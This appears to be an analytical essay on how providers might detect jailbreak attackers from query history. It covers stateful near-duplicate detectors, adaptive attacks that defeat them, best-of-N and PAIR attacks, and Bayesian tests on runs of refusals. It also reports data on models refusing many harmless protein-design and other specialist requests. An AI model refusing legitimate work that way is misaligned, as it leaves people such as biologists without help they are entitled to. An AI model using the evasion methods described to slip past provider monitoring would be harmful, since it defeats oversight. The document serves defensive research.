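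A ready-made jailbreak leaves some trace if people keep using it. Davies is mainly concerned with harmful projects that need many exchanges with a model, and anyone who uses a fixed template for such a project will send the same peculiar text repeatedly. If the template is popular, many accounts will send it. But the provider first has to recognise the text as a jailbreak, and past refusals can't help with that if the model has never refused the user.

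### What real traffic shows

How much history-based detection can achieve depends on whether real attackers mostly search for new attacks or mostly copy existing ones. There is little public evidence on this, partly because providers don't publish their logs.

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the data in *JailbreaksOverTime* as ten months of real user interactions, from February to December 2023. The dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries. The benign queries come from WildChat, a collection of real chat logs, but most of the jailbreaks are real only in the sense that people had shared the prompts online. For about 3,000 of them, the researchers took 76 prompts from a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks, and simulated which ones users might have chosen each day. Another 900 came mainly from online forums. Most of these prompts had a blank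 space for the harmful request, which the researchers filled in.

The researchers found only 54 jailbreaks in actual chat logs, all while cleaning the WildChat data, or about 0.3% of those queries. This is probably an undercount, because they checked by hand only the prompts that drew a toxic answer from a small model.

The dataset can't be used to estimate how common iterative and automated attacks are, because Piet and colleagues excluded jailbreaks that take several turns and prompts optimised by a program. They reasoned that such attacks take more resources and are less common. They also believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are universal. This is plausible, since people have more reason to share a prompt that works for many purposes, but it is an assumption of the study rather than a finding.

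The study gives better evidence on how fast shared jailbreaks change. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign queries. The detector is stateless, meaning it judges each prompt alone. Against ready-made jailbreaks, keeping a stateless detector up to date may help more than tracking users' past activity.

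Retraining a detector works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones. To catch those that don't, Piet and colleagues propose separating a suspicious prompt's template from the harmful request inside it, inserting other harmful requests, and checking whether the template works with those too. Even when allowed to flag 1% of benign queries, this method missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained detector had missed.

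In a larger study, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (September 2026), Zeng, Hasan and He audited 777,453 English conversations that real users had with 25 models. The conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset collected between April and August 2023, largely on a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers searched the users' messages for phrases typical of jailbreaks, aggressive demands and false claims of authority, which they group as coercion.

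Zeng and colleagues found coercion in 1.14% of first turns, 0.53% of second turns and 0.74% of twelfth turns. They take the early peak as a sign that users arrive with a prepared prompt. The amount of copying supports this, since their 6,403 jailbreak flags came from only 2,199 distinct texts, and one template accounted for 191 of them.

The pattern fits the idea that most people copy their jailbreaks, but several features of the audit would produce it anyway. A search for stock phrases easily finds well-known templates but misses people who reword a request in ordinary language, so it is biased towards copied jailbreaks. The figures by turn also include demand flags, which slightly outnumbered jailbreak flags. In samples checked by a language model, 82.4% of jailbreak flags were classified as genuine, compared with only 16.5% of demand flags, partly because harmless prompts asking for a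 "yes or no" answer had triggered them.

The more serious problem is that the dataset has no user identifiers. Someone who starts a new conversation after every refusal will appear as a series of unrelated first turns. The 191 copies of one template may have come from 191 people or from one. Zeng and colleagues also warn against treating their rates as typical of ordinary use, because visitors came to the site to test chatbots.

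Whichever explanation is right, a check limited to the current conversation has no earlier messages to examine on the first turn. Account-level monitoring could reveal the jailbreaks if they were part of searches spread over many conversations, but it might not help much if they were copied.

### Honest programs that look like attackers

Many long runs of refusals come from people trying to make models safer. Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. An outside company that ran a similar test on its own chatbot would accumulate many refused requests on its account within hours.

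AISI's work looks even more like an attack. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI testers asked a model for dangerous instructions and, when it refused, sent thousands of automated prompts until it complied.

Such testing is becoming more automated. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an agent that its developers trained to craft attacks step by step against any model they choose. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 30 hacking challenges for language models in which 1,674 participants made 214,271 attempts, or about 128 each. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, so honest testers and attackers have the same reason to automate.

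Programs that aren't testing anything also produce these traces. Suppose that a company's app sends 100,000 harmless queries a day, that a classifier blocks 0.05% of them, and that the app automatically resends each blocked query five times. If the classifier blocks every resend, the 50 original blocks become 300, all arriving at machine speed in groups of six identical requests. An AI agent that calls another model may even reword a refused request, because such agents often revise their approach without asking anyone. The log would then show an iterative search that no person chose to run.

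Some of these cases are easy to tell apart from an attack. An app that resends exactly the same text isn't adapting to the refusals, and a typical benchmark spreads its prompts over many subjects, whereas an attacker usually keeps returning to one. But research on repeated attempts has to pursue the same goals repeatedly. A provider could not have distinguished the best-of-N experiment by Hughes and colleagues from a real attack by looking at the traffic alone. An advance arrangement, such as AISI's exemption from bans, solves the problem for a few well-known testers, but a graduate student running the same experiment would probably not have one.

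## How are near-duplicate queries detected?

A provider has to detect that queries are similar before it can judge whether a long run of them came from an attacker or a graduate student. Researchers developed most of the detection methods to protect image classifiers, which attackers probe with thousands of slightly altered copies of one picture. Similarity is easier to define for pictures than for prompts, so the picture methods are a good place to start.

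### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

Chen and colleagues' detector starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. They trained the encoder to give nearly the same numbers to a picture and a rotated or brightened copy of it, and very different numbers to two different pictures. The detector saves these numbers under the user's account, either for a limited time or up to a limited number of queries.

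When a new query $q$ arrives, the detector finds the $k$ stored queries closest to it, $n_1$ to $n_k$, and takes the average distance:

$$d(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert E(q)-E(n_i)\rVert$$

Here $E$ is the encoder. The detector flags a query $q$ if $d(q)$ falls below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the pictures if someone sent the whole training set as queries in random order.

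They used $k = 50$. A larger $k$ allows a looser threshold at the same false positive rate, so an attacker has to make the queries less alike. This benefit mostly levelled off at about $k = 50$. A larger $k$ also delays detection, because the detector can't flag an account until it has stored $k$ queries from it.

The researchers then attacked their own system with two standard methods, NES and Boundary, and with versions adapted to evade the detector. The table includes the adapted attack that triggered the fewest detections while still succeeding most of the time.

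| Attack | Average queries | Average detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES, adapted | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |

The unmodified attacks triggered a flag every 51 queries, which is about as fast as a detector with $k = 50$ can work. The adapted attack made 138 queries from each account before being detected and succeeded 76% of the time. The encoder greatly improved detection. When the researchers compared raw pixels instead of the encoder's outputs, the adapted attack triggered only 12 detections.

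Chen and colleagues count the accounts an attacker would lose. Each detection cancels an account, so the adapted attack would use up about 97 to get one picture misclassified. They also estimate the cost for an attacker who stays on one account and somehow knows in advance which queries would raise a flag. At the prices Google then charged for image classification, avoiding every flag would raise the cost of the attack from about $20 to about $1,500 if the provider stored each user's last 10,000 queries. Storing them would cost the provider less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

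These are good results, but the 0.1% false positive rate applies to a user who sends unrelated pictures in random order, which few real users do.

### Fingerprints and a shared history

Counting accounts only helps if accounts are hard to get. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes the attacker has plenty, so its detector ignores accounts and compares each query with everyone's earlier queries. It reduces each picture to a small fingerprint to make the comparison fast enough.

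A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 255. Blacklight first rounds these values into coarse bands, which removes slight changes. It then slides a window of 20 values along the picture, one step at a time, which gives 3,053 overlapping pieces. It combines each piece with a secret random value and uses a hash function to turn the result into a number that nobody can practically turn back into the piece. Blacklight sorts these numbers and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint. The same picture always gives the same 50 numbers, but an attacker who doesn't know the secret value can't predict which pieces they come from.

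Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 pieces, so the fingerprint usually stays almost the same. Blacklight flags a new query if more than 25 of its 50 numbers also appear in any one stored fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image collections. It detected every attack before the attack succeeded, usually within two to seven queries, although detecting the Boundary attack took 19 to 48. Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures. Fingerprints for a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes, and the provider can clear them every day or two.

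Blacklight also responds differently to a flagged query. It refuses to answer but leaves the account open, so an honest user who is wrongly flagged loses one answer rather than the whole account. None of the attackers in the main tests succeeded within 100,000 queries, even though they kept going after being refused. On the same pictures, the detector by Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, which is expected because it clears its history after each flag and so makes only one detection per 51 queries. Between 78% and 100% of attackers who simply continued after a detection got past that detector.

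These figures describe attackers who had not found a good way to adapt to the defences. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues adapted six attacks and raised their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against four stateful defences, including both of these.

### Why better detection means more false flags

A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but it also flags more pictures that merely happen to look alike. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) expresses this trade-off as a formula for a detector that flags a query if its encoding lies within a distance $\tau$ of a stored one. Let $\alpha_{fp}$ be the chance that two unrelated honest queries lie that close together, and $\alpha_{det}$ the chance that an attacker's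 altered copy lies that close to the original.

The encoder may stretch or shrink distances. Suppose that it always multiplies them by a factor between $K_L$ and $K_U$. If the attacker changes the original by a random amount $\delta$, the detector can flag the copy only if $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \tau/K_L$. So the provider would like $\tau$ to be large. But if $M$ is the average distance between two honest queries, then $\tau$ can't exceed $K_U M/(1-\alpha_{fp})$ without causing more false positives than the provider has accepted. Putting the two together gives

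$$\alpha_{det}\;\le\;P\!\left(\lVert\delta\rVert\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the highest detection rate the provider can achieve. It falls if the provider tolerates fewer false positives, if honest queries lie closer together, or if the attacker makes bigger changes.

The formula doesn't help much in choosing a threshold. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% shrinks the distance on the right-hand side by less than 1%, so the ceiling hardly moves in the range a provider would care about. Experiments by Hooda and colleagues are more informative. They tested Blacklight and a similar detector on two large image collections. At every setting, catching more altered copies meant more false positives, and the trade-off got worse when the attacker made bigger changes. But bigger changes also gave the attacker less accurate information about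 how to alter the picture. Something similar probably holds for text, because an attacker who changes a prompt too much may no longer be asking for what they want.

$\alpha_{fp}$ describes a single pair of queries, so the chance of a false match also grows with the size of the history. Suppose two unrelated queries have a one-in-a-million chance of matching. If an account has 1,000 stored queries, a new honest query has about a 0.1% chance of matching at least one of them. If the provider pools a million queries from all its users, the chance is 63%, assuming the matches are independent. To get back to 0.1%, the provider would have to tighten the threshold until only one unrelated pair in a billion matched. Blacklight's low false positive rate was measured on test collections of 10,000 to 50,000 pictures, and a popular service would store far more.

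*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), a later proposal for detecting such attacks, argues that comparing a new query with one stored query at a time gives unstable results, since honest users' queries are sometimes unexpectedly similar. Averaging over 50 neighbours makes a single coincidence harmless, but the detector then has to wait for 50 queries.

### Similar pictures from a fixed camera

A security camera that sends a still every few seconds produces a long series of harmless near-duplicates. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on such stills, and it flagged them along with the attacks. When the researchers tuned Blacklight to stop flagging the stills, its average detection rate for attack queries fell from 97% to 67% on small pictures and from 91% to 54% on larger ones.

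Their own detector keeps a loose similarity test but adds a second step. A classifier usually calculates a probability for each possible label. In an attack, these probabilities tend to drift in a pattern because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. For camera stills, they should vary without a pattern. Once the detector has found at least 15 similar queries, it applies a standard statistical test for correlation between successive probabilities and raises a flag only if it finds correlation.

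Averaged over five attacks, this detector caught 100% of attack queries, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Its average false positive rate was 0 on small images and 0.06 on larger ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.42 for Blacklight's default settings. Lee and colleagues define this rate in one place as the share of harmless queries that were flagged, and in another as the share of flags that were mistaken. These can be very different numbers, so the 0.06 can't safely be compared with Blacklight's own figure of under 0.1%, though the comparison within the test is still useful. In a separate test on whole sequences, the detector flagged none of the harmless sequences.

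The second step looks for evidence that someone is reacting to the answers, which similarity alone can't provide. A chatbot provider could look for the same evidence in its safeguard classifier's scores, which it can see even if the user can't. I doubt this would work as well, because a best-of-N attack ignores the responses, so its scores need not show any pattern, while an honest person trying to improve a prompt reacts to every answer.

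### From pictures to prompts

Detectors that work on images don't necessarily work on other inputs. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, tested earlier stateful defences on programs that detect malicious software and found them much less effective. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't slightly change a software command, and has to replace it with another that does the same job. Rashid and Such's alternative combines several warning signs and reduced the success rate of attacks by more than 80%.

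Text has the same difficulty, since no word is 1% different from "bread". We therefore need another way to measure how far apart two prompts are, and there are two common choices.

One form of character-level matching uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one prompt into the other. Dividing this by the length of the longer prompt gives a number between 0 and 1. Blacklight's fingerprints also match characters when applied to text. Li and colleagues took the idea of fingerprinting from programs that detect plagiarism and spam.

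Meaning-based matching uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces for a piece of text, much as the encoder does for a picture. If $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of two prompts, their cosine distance is

$$1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of how people write instructions for labelling data, used the corresponding similarity scores for both methods to measure how much participants changed their instructions between attempts.

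Suppose a user has already sent the prompt "short poem about my cat". The table compares it with four later prompts. The edit distances are exact. The meaning distances would depend on the embedding model, so the table uses invented values that show the kind of pattern one would expect.

| Later prompt | Edit distance | Meaning distance (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| shoet poen abiut my cst | 0.17 | 0.55 |
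| brief verses on my kitty | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| short poem about my old cat | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| short poem about my car | 0.04 | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.2 for both measures, the edit distance flags the misspelled version but not the paraphrase, while the embedding does the opposite. Both flag the request that adds the word "old", although the user is only making an ordinary change to a draft. The request about a car has the smallest edit distance, even though it asks for a different poem.

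Character-level matching should work well against best-of-N attacks, especially if the detector converts everything to lower case first, but only an embedding is likely to connect the differently worded prompts of a PAIR attack. A provider that wants to catch both attacks has to run both measures and accept the false positives of each.

### A defence that learns during the attack

In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) use a small language model to rewrite every prompt before it reaches the chatbot, which avoids the need to choose a distance measure. They first trained this rewriter to turn disguised harmful requests back into plain ones, and then rewarded it when the chatbot refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones well.

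The rewriter keeps learning while in use. Whenever the chatbot refuses a prompt, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make a refusal more likely next time. An attacker who slightly changes a refused prompt should therefore be less likely to succeed. The system stores the history as changes to the rewriter rather than as a list of old queries.

An attack sends many similar prompts in a row, which could push the rewriter too far in one direction. To prevent this, the researchers split each adjustment $g$ into a part $g_{\parallel}$ that repeats the direction of recent adjustments and a part $g_{\perp}$ that is new. They then apply

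$$g'=\lambda g_{\parallel}+g_{\perp}$$

with $\lambda = 0.01$, which almost removes the repeated part. Without this step, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often.

The researchers tested five iterative attacks on OLMo 2 and Llama 3, but only four on GPT-4o mini, because the fifth needs access to the model's internals. They used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the results. Across all 14 combinations of attack and model, success rates were between 62% and 99% without the defence and between 23% and 38% with it. The table gives the results for LLMStinger, which was the strongest attack on all three undefended models.

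| Model | No defence | Rewriter that doesn't update | Rewriter that updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 47% | 33% |
| OLMo 2 | 90% | 57% | 37% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 62% | 36% |

More than half of the improvement comes from simply rewriting prompts, which needs no memory, and the rest comes from learning during the attack. The attacks still succeeded about a third of the time, and all three models are old.

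For harmless tasks, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to a reference answer. It improved from 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o mini, from 7.2 to 6.3 on OLMo 2, and from 7.4 to 7.0 on Llama 3, though the last change was not statistically significant. The rewriter that doesn't update did slightly better on all three, so learning made the improvement slightly smaller. Perplexity doesn't measure how many harmless prompts the system refused.

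The system treats every refusal as correct. If the chatbot refuses a biologist's ordinary question, the rewriter learns from that refusal, and reworded versions of the question become more likely to be refused too. If users share one rewriter, other biologists would have the same problem. A jailbreak that works on the first attempt produces no refusal, so the system doesn't learn from it.

A more selective approach stores only known attacks. *From static to adaptive* (2025) proposes a memory bank of attack signatures for recognising familiar jailbreaks quickly. This should produce fewer accidental matches than storing everyone's queries, but someone has to identify an attack before its signature can be added.

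### Near-duplicates in real chat traffic

There seems to be no published measurement from 2026 of how well near-duplicate detection finds attacks in real chatbot traffic. The Blacklight tests used image collections, and Kaneko and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless prompts from two standard datasets. However, several studies of real use show that honest people and programs routinely produce near-duplicates.

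Developers often resend exactly the same prompt. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) found that about 22,000 of 108,000 pairs of prompts, or 20%, were identical. A few developers sent the same prompt up to 13 times. These repeats fall within any distance threshold, because the distance between them is zero.

A detector can tolerate harmless repeated prompts by requiring more neighbours, but it then misses short attacks. With $k = 50$, a developer's 13 identical prompts would not raise a flag, and neither would a PAIR attack that succeeds within 20 queries on a new account. With $k = 10$, the detector could catch the PAIR attack if its prompts were close enough in meaning, but it would also flag the developer.

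Honest users can also edit prompts quickly. In *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (2024), people developing prompts at work spent a median of 32 seconds on each edit. At that rate, someone could make 40 small edits in just over 20 minutes, excluding the model's response time. Fiction writers may leave a similar record. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) assumes that people writing stories with a chatbot keep editing the same prompt, and it groups prompts with similar wording to reconstruct the sequence of edits. A detector that used the same measure to look for attacks would also flag these writers.

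Automated use is a bigger problem for a pooled history. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one template in as many as 81,196 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chat logs. Blacklight's rule, applied to text, could flag all but the first of these if the template made up most of each prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes similar families of prompts from programs that generate images or label data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traced huge spikes in WildChat's daily traffic to templates for tasks such as translation. The number of distinct internet addresses rose as well, so similar queries from many addresses are not a reliable sign of an attack.

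Different people also ask the same things independently. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found many repeated prompts, both by exact matching and by comparing embeddings, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Even matching jailbreaks may come from unconnected people, because *WildChat* (2024) reports that many jailbreaks in its logs are exact copies of prompts circulating online.

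A provider could remove most of the harmless matches by counting only near-duplicates of refused queries, since a model rarely refuses routine requests such as translating a sentence. The remaining matches still might not prove much about a person's intent. To measure the detector's accuracy, the provider would also need to know which accounts in its logs belonged to attackers, and it couldn't learn that from the detector's own flags.

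## What does a run of refusals prove about a person?

The chance that a user with three refusals in a row is an attacker depends on how often attackers get three in a row, how often honest users do, and what share of all users are attackers. That share is called the base rate, and it is easy to forget when reading a suspicious log.

### Starting from the base rate

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of one in five becomes odds of 1 to 4:

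$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(H\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid H)}$$

Here $A$ means the user is an attacker, $H$ means the user is honest, and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common the evidence is among attackers than among honest users.

In an invented example, one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and some pattern of refusals appears in 50% of attackers and 0.1% of other users. The pattern has a likelihood ratio of 500, but the odds that a user is an attacker start at 1 to 9,999, so the pattern raises them only to about 1 to 20. About 5% of users who show the pattern are attackers.

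| | Pattern | No pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Honest users | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

If the provider banned everyone who showed the pattern, it would ban 20 honest people for every attacker and still miss half the attackers.

A second signal might be 100 times more common among attackers, appearing in 50% of them and 0.5% of honest users. Of the 1,050 users already flagged, 25 attackers and 5 honest users would also show it. About 83% of users with both signals would therefore be attackers.

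This works only if the signals are independent, meaning that among attackers, and separately among honest users, having one signal doesn't make the other more likely. If the second signal measures the same thing as the first, all 1,050 flagged users will show it and the probability stays at 5%. Real signals usually overlap in part. For example, near-duplicate queries often follow refusals, because honest people reword refused questions too. A provider that multiplies the two likelihood ratios would count some of the same evidence twice.

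The result also depends heavily on the share of users who are attackers, which providers don't publish. The first pattern alone would give a probability of 33% if one user in 1,000 were an attacker, but 0.5% if one in 100,000 were.

### Adding up the evidence after each query

A provider sees queries one at a time and has to decide when it has seen enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for this kind of problem in the 1940s. The test adds the logarithm of each observation's likelihood ratio to a running score and stops when the score reaches a threshold. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

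Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models refuse 60% of attackers' queries and 2% of everyone else's. A refusal then adds $\ln(0.60/0.02)=3.40$ to the score, and an answer adds $\ln(0.40/0.98)=-0.90$. The threshold depends on the errors the provider will accept. If it accepts a 0.01% chance of flagging an honest user ($\alpha$) and a 10% chance of missing an attacker ($\beta$), the threshold is

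$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.0001}\approx 9.1$$

Three straight refusals give a score of 10.2, which is enough to cross the threshold. A typical attacker's score rises by 1.68 per query and crosses the threshold after five or six queries.

The test also has a lower threshold, here −2.3, at which it stops and clears the user. Three answers in a row are enough to reach it. But the provider can't stop watching at that point, or attackers would start with three harmless questions. The provider could restart the score at zero, but then an honest user who sends 1,000 queries goes through about 300 tests. With a 0.01% error rate for each, that user's chance of a false flag is up to about 3%.

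The provider could instead let the score keep falling. An ordinary honest user's score falls by 0.81 per query on average, so after 1,000 queries it would be around −810. Someone who stole that account could then get about 240 refusals in a row before crossing the threshold.

The threshold of 9.1 also does not account for the base rate of attackers. It corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9,000, so if one user in 10,000 is an attacker, a user who just reaches it has only a 47% chance of being one. To be 95% sure, the provider would need a threshold of about 12.2, or four straight refusals.

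### Honest people who get many refusals

The test assumes that every honest user gets refusals 2% of the time. An honest specialist, such as a biologist, might get them 30% of the time. The specialist's score would then rise by $0.3\times3.40-0.7\times0.90=0.39$ per query on average. If the provider keeps adding to the score, it will cross the threshold after about 23 queries.

A higher threshold only delays this. If it is doubled to 18.2, the specialist crosses it after about 46 queries instead of 23. With these weights, the score tends to rise for anyone whose refusal rate is above 21%, so all of them eventually cross any threshold, however honest they are.

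Models do refuse some harmless work at these rates. In August 2026, Jordan sent six models thousands of prompts from public test collections (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each of three models refused. The Opus 5 figures include prompts that Anthropic's classifier blocked, while the other two columns leave out a few blocked prompts.

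| Collection of harmless prompts | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| PHTest | 4.8% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 23.6% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject | 28.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% |

These collections consist of harmless prompts that look dangerous, so an ordinary user would see far lower rates, such as the 0.05% for Anthropic's newer classifiers. But some people's jobs consist largely of such requests.

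How often models refuse depends heavily on the field. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, found explicit refusal rates between 0% and 0.44% across four models. Rates can be much higher in protein design. For *RefusalBench* (2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues wrote 47 harmless requests about human proteins and sent each one five times to 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from 0% for several models to 91.5% for Kimi K2.6.

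Each harmless request had a counterpart with the same task, but for a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. Comparing the refusal rates for the two groups gives a rough idea of how much we can infer about a request from a refusal.

| Model | Refused, harmless | Refused, dangerous target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 1.5 |
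| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 1.04 |

With a ratio of 27, three independent refusals would reach Wald's threshold of 9.1, while with a ratio of 1.3 it would take 35. Newer models have replaced several of these models, but it is still true that the more often a model refuses harmless requests, the less each refusal proves. Even the ratio of 27 overstates what a refusal shows about the person, because the requests about dangerous proteins were also phrased as ordinary research.

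A lack of refusals can be equally uninformative. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse, and sent each one five times. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused one of the 75 attempts, so an attacker using one of these models would have an almost clean record.

### Counting one mistake many times

Wald's test in this form also assumes that each refusal is a separate piece of evidence. But if a filter wrongly blocks a biologist's request about an enzyme, it will probably block the next request about that enzyme too, and the log will then show two refusals that came from one mistake.

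This can change the result a great deal. Suppose the filter still refuses 2% of honest queries, but all of them come from the 2% of honest users whose work it always blocks. It still refuses each attacker query independently, with a probability of 60%.

| | Refusals spread evenly | Refusals concentrated in 2% of honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with three straight refusals | 21.6% | 21.6% |
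| Honest users with three straight refusals | 0.0008% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 27,000 | 10.8 |
| Chance that such a user is an attacker | 73% | 0.1% |

The average refusal rate for honest users is 2% in both columns, so a provider that looked only at the average couldn't tell which column described its users. Among a million users in the right-hand column, about 22 attackers and 20,000 honest people would have three straight refusals.

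Real refusals seem closer to the right-hand column than one might expect. Jordan sent each refused prompt four more times, except those from the harmful collections. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of the prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers, or about 22% to 35% under a looser rule for answers on which the judges disagreed. Either way, most of these prompts got consistent results, and Jordan concludes that a first refusal is usually stable. If an honest user resends a prompt that the model will always refuse, the extra refusals add no information about the user's request.

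In the protein tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts, counting a prompt as refused if the model refused it in most of five attempts. Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, 21 of them harmless. An honest protein designer who switched from 4.6 to 4.7 could have gone from occasional to constant refusals without changing their work. A score calibrated on the older model would make this look like a sudden change in the user's behaviour.

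Refusals can also cause more refusals. In another experiment, Jordan asked nine models for mildly critical opinions about types of institution. Each question came either first in the conversation or after an unrelated request designed to draw a refusal. Five of the models answered less often after the unrelated request, by 12 to 31 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 31% of the questions when they came first and 0.3% when they came second. Two Opus models answered more often when the questions came second. The set of questions was narrow, but the experiment shows that a second refusal in a conversation may be partly a reaction to the first. A refusal in a new conversation avoids this problem, but it may still come from the same error in the same filter.

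### Correcting the score

One remedy is to compare users with others who do similar work. If honest specialists get refusals 30% of the time, the provider can use 30% instead of 2% in the test. A refusal then adds only $\ln(0.60/0.30)=0.69$, an answer subtracts 0.56, and the honest specialist's score falls on average. But the test becomes much slower at catching an attacker who works on the same topic.

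The topics would have to be narrow. Anthropic's models refused 44% of the harmless protein requests overall, but 10% of those about predicting structures and 84% of those about designing enzymes. A single baseline for protein design would make honest enzyme designers look suspicious. The baseline should also depend on the model and the app's instructions to it. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative instructions on five models. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 27 to 87 points.

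Refusal rates may also depend on language. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of medical questions overall but 2% of those in Zulu. The Zulu figure represents only eight refusals out of 400, so the difference is uncertain, but comparing everyone to a worldwide refusal rate could unfairly penalise people who write in certain languages.

A provider could also give less weight to repeated refusals. It could use a near-duplicate detector to group similar queries, give the first refusal in each group its full weight, and halve the weight with each further refusal. Repeated refusals of one request would then add at most $3.40\times2=6.8$, which is below the threshold. This would protect honest users who keep resending a question, but also a best-of-N attacker who sends a thousand variations of one. The provider would need to treat persistence as a separate signal, based on how often honest users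 persist.

The most promising remedy is to have a person or a slower, more careful model review the refused queries and count those that should have been answered as answered. Suppose this review overturns 90% of the honest specialist's refusals and mistakenly overturns 10% of the attacker's. The table compares the methods using the invented rates from before.

| Method | Specialist's average change per query | Attacker's average change per query | Queries before the attacker crosses |
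|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | +0.39 | +1.68 | about 5 |
| Baseline of 30% for the topic | −0.18 | +0.19 | about 47 |
| Review of refusals | −0.77 | +1.42 | about 6 |

Review does much better here because it gives the provider new information about each query, whereas a topic baseline only reduces the weight of the old information. But review helps only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the original filter. If both follow the same overly broad rule about enzymes, the review will confirm the mistaken refusals, and the specialist will be back to gaining 0.39 per query.

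Recording what produced each refusal would also help. About half of the Opus 5 refusals that Jordan counted across all the collections came from Anthropic's input classifier rather than from the model. Of the 794 prompts that the classifier blocked, 517 (65%) came from collections labelled harmless. This suggests that a provider should measure the two kinds of refusal separately. The share of blocks that are mistakes may be different in real traffic, because most of the prompts in the test were harmless.

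### What people do after a refusal

To use persistence as evidence, a provider has to know how honest people react to refusals. Many seem to give up. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied logs in which the same model had refused some prompts and answered others that were almost identical. Since the difference was partly due to chance, Kireyev could estimate how a refusal affected what the user did next. In seven of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

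In one of those six, users of GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed about 8 points more likely to write again after a refusal, though the uncertainty ranged from a fall of 6 to a rise of 22. Kireyev attributes the increase to persistent users who retried the refused request. If most people leave after a refusal, those who retry are unusual, so persistence is somewhat informative. However, the study measured only whether the user sent another message in the same conversation, so someone who reworded the request in a new chat would count as having left.

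*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 American undergraduates. One student asked ChatGPT to answer an interview question about being qualified for a job. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications, so the student asked how to answer the question instead and got a usable outline. Another student wanted to compare two pages of a colouring book. ChatGPT said it couldn't see images, and the student replied with an insult and left.

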